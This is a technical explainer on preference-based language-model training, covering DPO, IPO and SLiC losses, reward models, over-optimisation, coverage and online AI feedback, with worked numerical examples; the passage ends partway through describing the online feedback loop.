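# Direct alignment from preferences as a policy-learning step: separate reward learning and exploration

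## Preferences, reward models and policies

Direct alignment from preferences (DAP) is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between possible answers. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the one an annotator preferred. Supervised learning on these examples raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The best-known DAP method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), appeared in 2023. It removed the reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and the reinforcement learning that older systems ran on those scores. Some researchers have since brought back the reward model and use the DAP loss only to update the language model. They disagree about when a separate reward model is worth adding, and about how much it helps to use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses people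 compare.

### Prompts, responses and pairs

A language model takes a prompt, x, and produces a response, y, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). This makes the model a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that this setting is much simpler than controlling a robot or playing a game, because the prompt is the whole situation and the complete response is a single action. The episode ends after that action because the response does not determine the next prompt.

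Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, so that it replies to a request instead of merely continuing the text. They then keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, π_ref, and later training keeps the policy close to it.

To collect a preference pair, a developer draws a prompt, samples two responses to it from an existing model, and has an annotator pick the better one. The annotator can be a person or another language model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, write the result as a prompt with a preferred response y⁺ and a less preferred one y⁻, and stress that the model that generates the responses is often not the model in training. Annotators can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, the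 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

Comparisons have a practical advantage over other kinds of feedback because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. In some domains, people also find it easier to compare two items than to give either one an absolute score, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

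### Turning comparisons into scores

A label records only that one response beat another. To get something finer out of it, researchers assume that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of a comparison. Bradley and Terry published this model in 1952:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

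The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose one summary of a news story has a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the first summary 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

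The model is an approximation. It gives each response one score, so it has no room for a cycle in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that mistakes vanish as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues expected real raters to slip at some constant rate however obvious the choice, and they built in a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Labels are noisy in practice too. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. (Two independent annotators facing a gap of 1 would agree only about 61% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, so if the model holds, a good share of those pairs had wider gaps.)

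Nobody observes the true scores. A reward model, r_φ, estimates them. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, swap the layer that predicts the next token for one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the observed labels are as probable as possible. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻))]

Here E is the average over the pairs in the data. In the example of the two summaries, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the summary with the higher score and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other. A training step widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second, where the gradient is nearly three times as large.

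A reward model trained this way is useful but far from exact. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, leaving out a different one each time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers in the left-out group with 69.6%. This is close to how often the labellers agreed with each other, so noise in the labels probably accounts for much of the error.

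### Training the policy against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the standard goal is to find the policy π_θ that maximises

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses, so it favours responses that the reward model rates highly. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes moving away from the reference policy. It is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference incurs a penalty of 0.23 points of reward, and the shift is worth making only if the response outscores its alternatives by roughly that much.

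*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer per prompt, and it keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate. A reward model is trained on a limited sample of text, and a policy optimised against it tends to move towards responses that it scores too highly. Past some point the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) notes in its review of earlier experiments that the penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it.

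Two-stage training fits a reward model first and then trains the policy against it. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Early large systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for the second stage. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter result to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3.

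The method worked but was hard to run. A response is a sequence of discrete choices, so the gradient of its score can't be backpropagated through the sampling to the network's weights, and PPO has to estimate it. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and subtracts the penalty. It then compares each result with the prediction of another network, the value model, which is used to make the estimate less noisy. Each update makes a response more likely if its result exceeds the prediction and less likely otherwise, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the policy.

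All this takes at least four models at once, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts their combined memory use at nearly four times that of the policy alone. That figure assumes the four models are similar in size, but InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a value model initialised from it, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy.

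The other complaint was that RLHF was fragile. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an open reproduction of PPO-based RLHF that needed many implementation tricks even though it collected no new labels during training. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build a working RLHF pipeline in the open, and most openly available "aligned" models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

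A direct loss avoids the estimation problem. Both responses are already in the data, so the exact gradient takes little compute, and training needs only the policy and the reference policy. Three losses recur in this research: DPO, identity policy optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They use the same inputs but apply different functions to them.

The family has two names, with no technical difference between them. Guo and colleagues call its members "direct alignment from preferences" (DAP) methods, a name *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) still used in November 2026. The 2024 paper on over-optimisation by Rafailov and colleagues calls the same three losses "direct alignment algorithms" (DAAs), as do Lambert's textbook and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025).

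In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still wins out over the simpler direct methods in the later training of language models, for reasons he concedes are hard to quantify. Part of that success comes from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and nobody has to state a preference.

### Three jobs

Any system that trains a language model on preferences must learn what people prefer, update the policy, and choose which responses to show annotators. In work on simulated robots and Atari games that preceded these systems, Christiano and colleagues gave each task its own process. One process trained the policy by reinforcement learning against the current reward estimate. Another selected pairs of short video clips of the policy's behaviour and sent them to a human to compare. A third refitted the reward estimate to all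 the comparisons collected so far. The processes ran in parallel, each passing its output to the next.

In the language-model recipes that followed, the choice of comparisons got much less attention. Ouyang and colleagues mostly compared responses from their supervised models, with some from PPO-trained ones. The DPO recipe starts from a finished dataset, often a public one. Neither recipe includes a step that selects responses by how informative their comparison would be.

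A direct loss can fit the preference labels and update the policy in a single step. In DPO, a response's score is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. This score acts as an implicit reward, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward network.

The same loss can also be used for policy learning alone. A separate reward model learns from the annotators' labels and then scores new pairs of responses from the policy. The response with the higher score counts as preferred, and the direct loss trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The formula doesn't depend on where the label came from. Developers again have to train and store a reward model, but they still need no value model and no estimated policy gradient. If the reward model comes with a measure of its uncertainty, a system can also use that measure to guide exploration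 by choosing which responses to compare. Liu and colleagues designed their system around this use.

| System | Learning preferences | Updating the policy | Choosing comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Several reward predictors, averaged | Reinforcement learning | Pairs on which the predictors disagree most |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | One reward model | PPO | Samples, mostly from supervised models |
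| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | DPO loss | The same DPO loss | Fixed dataset |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Reward model with an uncertainty estimate | DPO, IPO or SLiC loss | Active exploration guided by the uncertainty |

Switching from PPO-based RLHF to DPO removes the separate reward model and replaces the reinforcement-learning step. It usually also replaces responses that the policy generates during training with a fixed set that another model produced earlier. If one system then outperforms the other, any of these changes could be the cause, and identifying which one requires experiments that vary them one at a time.

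## How a direct loss trains a policy from preference pairs

DPO has the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that this objective has an exact closed-form solution. The solution can be rearranged to give, for any policy, a reward function for which that policy is the best one. They could therefore train the policy with the loss that normally trains a reward model.

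### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and a reward r(x, y) for every possible response. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The exponential factor scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its reward. The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of these scaled values over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

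The proof takes two steps. First, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Then put this expression into the objective in place of the reward. The reference policy cancels, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π_θ equals π*.

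Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Optimal probability | β · log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The products add up to 2.79, which is Z. The optimal policy gives C the most probability but keeps some on A and B, because dropping them would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the reward. Its objective value is 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy and 0.39 for always answering C. With β at 10, the optimal probabilities stay near the reference, at 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and with β at 0.1 almost all the probability goes to C.

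Nobody can compute Z for a real language model because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the sum by using the formula in the other direction. The last column of the table shows β times the log of each response's optimal probability over its reference probability. These values are the original rewards shifted down by 1.03, which is β log Z. The shift is the same for every response to the prompt, and under the Bradley-Terry model only differences between rewards affect a comparison. The unknown constant therefore drops out:

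P(y beats y′) = σ(β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π*(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)))

This makes β log(π_θ / π_ref) an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it is no less expressive than a separate reward network. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy. Every reward function is equivalent in this sense to one that some policy's log-ratios express exactly.

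It is convenient to write the difference between the two log-ratios as a single number, the gap:

ρ = log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

The DPO loss is then

L_DPO = −E[log σ(βρ)]

This is the usual reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of the network's scores. In effect, it trains a classifier to tell which response was preferred. Each training step needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference policy. Lambert notes that because the reference policy never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and cut peak memory by half.

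Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with both changes multiplied by β · σ(−βρ). This weight is close to β when the implicit rewards rank the pair badly wrong, half of β at the start of training, and close to zero once they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

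Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as two-stage training, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and then optimises a policy against it. This holds even if the annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a best-fitting reward exists. The proof assumes exact optimisation over all possible policies and rewards, so any difference between the two methods in practice must come from limited data, limited network capacity or imperfect optimisation.

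### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. Human raters comparing the two directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The researchers had no working PPO baseline for single-turn dialogue, because the public PPO model they tried never did better than Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they used as the starting point for DPO.

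These results made DPO popular, but they are weak evidence about which method is better today. The models were small, and the comparison with PPO on real preference data used only one dataset and one implementation. The paper left open how DPO would scale and whether it would over-optimise.

### IPO and SLiC

The DPO loss has no minimum on a pair that annotators always decide the same way. The Bradley-Terry model can predict a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as that difference grows, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a preference can easily look certain by accident, as when 80% of people would prefer one response but the dataset holds a single label for the pair. They trained small policies to choose among three actions, using three comparisons in which the first action beat both others. DPO drove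 the probability of that action to 1 at every value of β they tried.

They also suggest that two-stage training suffers less from this because, in practice, reward models underfit such labels and assign finite scores, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early restores some of it.

Their alternative, IPO, changes the reward. Instead of a Bradley-Terry score, a response's reward is its probability of beating a random response from the distribution that produced the data. (*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the opponent as a draw from the reference policy, which amounts to the same thing if the reference policy generated the pairs.) This reward never exceeds 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. The exact solution again links rewards to log-ratios, and the resulting loss is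 a regression:

L_IPO = E[(ρ − 1/(2β))²]

The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting each pair in both orders. The gap should be 1/β with the winner first and 0 with the loser first, so the best compromise is halfway between them. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO's optimum at β = 1 gives the winner a probability of 0.62, while under DPO that probability approaches 1.

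SLiC came from a different tradition. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published it in the same month as DPO and used the hinge loss familiar from support vector machines. Their loss requires the log-probability of the preferred response to exceed that of the other by a fixed margin. It doesn't involve the reference policy at all. A second term, ordinary supervised training on good responses, keeps the model close to where it started and saves holding a second copy of the weights in memory. Later papers, such as Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, drop the second term and write the hinge in terms of the same gap as DPO and IPO:

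L_SLiC = E[max(0, 1 − βρ)]

*Cal-DPO* (2024) lists not needing the Bradley-Terry model as a possible advantage of SLiC and IPO. The two losses still use the labels differently. Suppose the policy can fit each pair freely, β is 0.1, and 80% of annotators prefer the first of two responses. The loss is lowest at a gap of 13.9 for DPO, 3 for IPO and 10 for SLiC. If the share rises to 99%, the best gaps become 46, 4.9 and 10. Under DPO, the increase therefore counts as a very large difference in quality. The IPO gap is proportional to the margin of victory, while the SLiC gap depends only on which response the majority chose.

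Each loss also suits a different kind of annotator. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) show in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that the logistic loss used in DPO recovers a hidden reward if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The squared loss recovers one if a response's probability of winning is 0.5 plus half the difference in reward. Real annotators probably don't follow either model exactly.

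### The three losses on one pair

Consider a pair partway through training. The preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The other has a log-ratio of −1 and is about 0.37 times as likely. The gap is 3. At β = 0.1 the losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(0.3) = 0.55
- IPO: (3 − 5)² = 4
- SLiC: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

The sizes aren't comparable across losses, since multiplying a loss by a constant rescales it without moving its minimum. For example, multiplying the IPO loss by β² turns the 4 into 0.04. It is more useful to look at how strongly each loss widens the gap and where the widening stops. The table gives the negative of each loss's slope, so training widens the gap where the number is positive and narrows it where the number is negative.

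| Gap ρ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.027 | −10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −30 | 0 |

DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, but at a diminishing rate. IPO widens the gap until it reaches 5 and narrows it if it goes further. SLiC widens it with constant strength until it reaches 10, after which the pair no longer affects training.

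*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places all three in one family, in which any suitable convex function of βρ gives a direct loss. While the policy is still near the reference, smooth losses such as DPO and IPO each combine a term that widens the gap with a penalty on the square of the gap, and they differ mainly in the weight they give the penalty. The same β therefore has a different effect in different losses, and DPO needs a larger β than IPO to keep the policy equally close to the reference.

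Tang and colleagues tested this on summarisation, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They varied β for each loss and evaluated the policy throughout training. IPO did best with β around 1, and DPO and SLiC did best with β nearer 10. Their IPO loss uses a target of 1/β, so their values don't carry over directly to the formula above. With β tuned, the losses reached similar peak performance at similar distances from the reference policy.

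Other comparisons favour one loss over another. Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss beat the logistic loss on a summarisation benchmark, and they suggest a theoretical reason. The logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, so a policy can come close to the minimum loss while its gap is still far from the right value, whereas the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Xu and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on fixed data with all three losses at β = 0.1. Averaged over three tasks, the trained models beat human-written reference texts 77.2% of the time with DPO, 80.1% with IPO and 82.6% with SLiC. But the standard deviation for IPO was 6.8 points over three runs, and if Tang and colleagues are right, using the same β puts some losses at a greater disadvantage than others. Lambert thinks the choice of loss matters far less than the starting model and the data. The experiments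 here fit that view reasonably well, though they cover few tasks.

### Both probabilities can fall

All three losses depend on the policy only through the gap. The pair above had log-ratios of +2 and −1, a gap of 3. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same gap and therefore the same loss, even though the preferred response is now only 0.14 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the other response only 0.007 times as likely.

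This happens in training. Lambert describes it as preference displacement, in which DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more. The lost probability moves to responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which the loss doesn't prevent this. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and annotators compare only the first two. If the loss is lowest when the first is twice as likely as the second, then probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 minimize it, but so do 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, which put nearly all the probability on a response that nobody has judged. They prove that the IPO optimum is unique if the data covers every response the reference policy can produce, which no dataset for a language model does.

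The KL penalty in the original objective would rule out the second of those policies, because it averages over everything the policy might produce. The direct losses are derived from that objective but constrain the policy only on responses in the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of both DPO and IPO, which keep the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own reference value.

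IPO's fixed target can also leave a policy favoring the worse response even when its loss is zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant margin to the reference policy's log-ratio between the better and worse responses. At β = 0.1 the margin is 5. If the reference policy made the worse response e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as the better one, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes it e³ (about 20) times as likely. Ratios that large are common between whole responses, since a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens.

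An extra loss term can help keep the probabilities from shifting. The supervised term in the original SLiC does this for good responses, and Cal-DPO adds a loss that calibrates the implicit rewards. Neither fully solves the problem. When Zhao and colleagues applied SLiC directly to human-labelled pairs, its hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length. They suspected this happened because other models had written the responses in the data. Lambert says nobody knows how much displacement harms the final model, but considers it one possible reason why training on fresh responses can work better.

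### When annotators disagree

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score shared by all annotators. Under this model, a split vote implies that two responses are close in quality, but the annotators may want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies what DPO learns when annotators' preferences differ. It assumes several types of user, each following the Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards, and takes the average reward across types as the right goal for a single policy.

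DPO doesn't maximise that average. With enough data, its implicit reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often each response wins against the other responses in the dataset. IPO has the Borda count as its explicit objective. One of their examples concerns the length of summaries:

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
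| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have a higher average reward than the medium summary, but DPO ranks the medium summary first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of them. It wins because two of the three types prefer it each time. With a uniform reference policy and β at 1, DPO would make the medium summary only slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.336 against 0.332 for each of the others. The best policy for the average reward would give the medium summary 0.26 and the others 0.37 each. DPO's main failing in this example is that strong opposing preferences cancel out, so the policy barely moves from the reference.

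The Borda count also depends on which responses the dataset contains. In another of their examples, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the top two, even with unlimited labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for IPO by writing the optimal policy as a function of the preferences, the reference policy and the distribution of sampled responses. To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136.

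A reward model trained on the same labels would have the same problem, because anonymous votes don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the first of two responses. Everyone might prefer it slightly, by a reward difference of 0.4. Or two-thirds might prefer it by 2.2 while the other third prefers the second response by 9.2, which makes the average difference −1.6. Both populations produce the same votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average reward from such data.

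If each annotator labels two pairs and the dataset records which labels came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much annotators vary and approximately correct the DPO loss. If every user type labels every pair, an exact direct loss exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. With more than three types, every direct loss that finds the right policy provably has to discard the pairs on which types disagree.

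One experiment tested the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the new loss raised this to 71.7%. The same change raised a separate reward model's agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. The comparison favors the new loss, because the simulation kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and real annotators would have had to supply those extra labels.

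Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that whether to average at all is partly a political question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged groups more weight. For developers who want the average and know each annotator's type, they suggest training one reward model per type, averaging the scores, and using the result to relabel the pairs. A direct loss can then train the policy on the new labels. This method uses all the data and avoids reinforcement learning, but it requires training and storing several reward models.

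## Fixed datasets and freshly sampled responses

Most preference datasets contain responses that some model produced before training began. Early in training the policy usually gives similar answers, so the labels are a good guide for judging them. Each update changes the policy's answers but not the dataset, so after many updates the policy may favour answers unlike any that annotators compared. If those answers are poor, the dataset has no comparisons that show it, and the loss can keep falling while the model gets worse.

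Developers can respond either by training more cautiously on the fixed pairs or by sampling new responses from the policy as it trains and having those labelled.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the responses in a dataset include those that a good policy would produce. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure it by comparing a policy π with π_data, the distribution that generated the responses. For a single prompt the coefficient is

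C(π) = Σ_y π(y | x)² / π_data(y | x)

It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical, and a higher number means worse coverage.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the data. The coefficient C(π) is 1.7 for a policy that always answers A, 2.6 for one that always answers B, and 100 for one that always answers C. A dataset of 1,000 pairs would contain response C about 20 times. Guarantees of this kind limit the shortfall in quality to an amount proportional to the square root of C(π)/N, where N is the number of pairs. A policy that always answers C therefore needs 60 times as much data as one that always answers A for the same guarantee.

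An algorithm that allows for its own uncertainty can do nearly as well as the policy that always answers A, provided the data cover A. The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the worst-covered policy, which has a coefficient of 100 here, even if A is the best answer. DPO treats its estimated rewards as exact, so a few lucky wins for C can pull the policy towards it, however much evidence there is about A and B. For a language model, worst-case coverage is always poor because almost every possible response is missing from the data.

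### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct training has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation there too. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. A lower β gave the policy a larger KL budget, which let it move further from the reference. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, at four points during training and again at the end.

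With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with large KL budgets performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept increasing. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO also kept models closer to the reference at a given β, but β has a different effect in each loss, so this comparison doesn't show which loss is safest.

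A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted the results well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure true quality cheaply while a policy trained against an imperfect copy. For reinforcement learning the relationship was

R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

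and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If R is the improvement over the starting model, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the data don't single out this formula.

The decline does not show up in the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. Barla and colleagues likewise found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one available. To stop at the right time, a developer therefore has to sample responses from the policy and judge them, which online training already involves.

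Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer answers are only part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to make a short series of three-way choices, using three demonstrations and a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences that the data did not contain, so the effect is not specific to large language models. Larger models also show the decline. In the 2026 experiments by Barla and colleagues, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply.

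### More cautious offline training

The direct losses are meant to keep the policy near the reference. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain why this restraint weakens in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Near the reference, DPO and IPO include a penalty on the square of the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. The gradient of that penalty points the same way as the gradient of the KL penalty if the current policy generated the pairs, but if the reference policy generated them, this holds only while the two policies are close. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients agreed well at high β, but at low β the agreement fell quickly and could turn negative.

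Their remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by an importance weight, which is the probability of the pair under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference:

w = (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) · (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −1 has a weight of e, or about 2.7. If the log-ratios are −2 and −5, the gap and the unweighted loss are the same, but the weight is 0.0009. The policy has become less likely to produce either response, so the pair has almost no effect on training. A cap on the weights stops a few extreme ratios from dominating the update. Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation than with the unweighted losses, especially at low β, and better performance than other methods designed for the problem.

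The correction reproduces the online loss on average only if the reference policy generated the data and can produce every response that the current policy can. A tiny weight stops a pair from pushing the policy further away, but it doesn't pull the policy back.

PEPO, a method from Barla and colleagues, treats disagreement between models as a sign of weak evidence. It splits the dataset into several parts and trains a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then corrects the resulting policies' probabilities to a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If labels that favor a response by chance lead one policy to overrate it, the others are unlikely to do the same because they trained on different labels.

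PEPO's shortfall relative to a comparison policy provably depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on the worst-covered policy. Earlier methods with such guarantees needed to know the distribution that generated the responses. But the proof applies only to the tabular case, where the policy can set the probability of every response independently, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. That number is enormous for a language model, so the theorem supports the idea behind the method but doesn't give a usable bound.

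The experiments are more encouraging. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of test instructions, PEPO's win rate against the starting model levelled off, while DPO's fell. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of the time with a Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χ²PO, which uses a different penalty for leaving the reference, and 69.7% for DPO with an added supervised term. With Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The training data came from a pool of models that included GPT-4. This violated the assumptions behind the two rival methods. Barla and colleagues found a narrower gap in a synthetic test where the reference policy had generated the responses. PEPO has to run several adapters to produce each answer and doesn't yield a single model that a developer can train further.

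*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty more formally. It first trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled pairs, then uses the rest as calibration pairs to work out which reward differences are plausible for a new pair. It trains the final policy on unlabelled pairs, assuming the least favourable plausible difference for each. The method's guarantee holds for finite datasets if the preference model is correct and new pairs resemble the calibration pairs. The paper also proves that this caution can leave a bias that more unlabelled data will not remove. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the method was slightly better than ordinary DPO on two measures. It ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5%, and its prediction sets, which list the rankings it considers plausible, were 2.78% smaller.

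### Online AI feedback

Caution limits the damage from missing comparisons, but it doesn't supply them. Guo and colleagues start from the observation that developers usually collect preference data before training, and their method, online AI feedback (OAIF), collects it during training instead. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the loop:

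1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Prompt a separate language model to choose the better response.
3. Apply a direct loss to the labelled pair and update the policy.
4. Draw another prompt and sample from the updated policy.

The loss can be DPO, IPO or SLiC. A language model labels the pairs because asking people to judge new ones at every step would cost too much.

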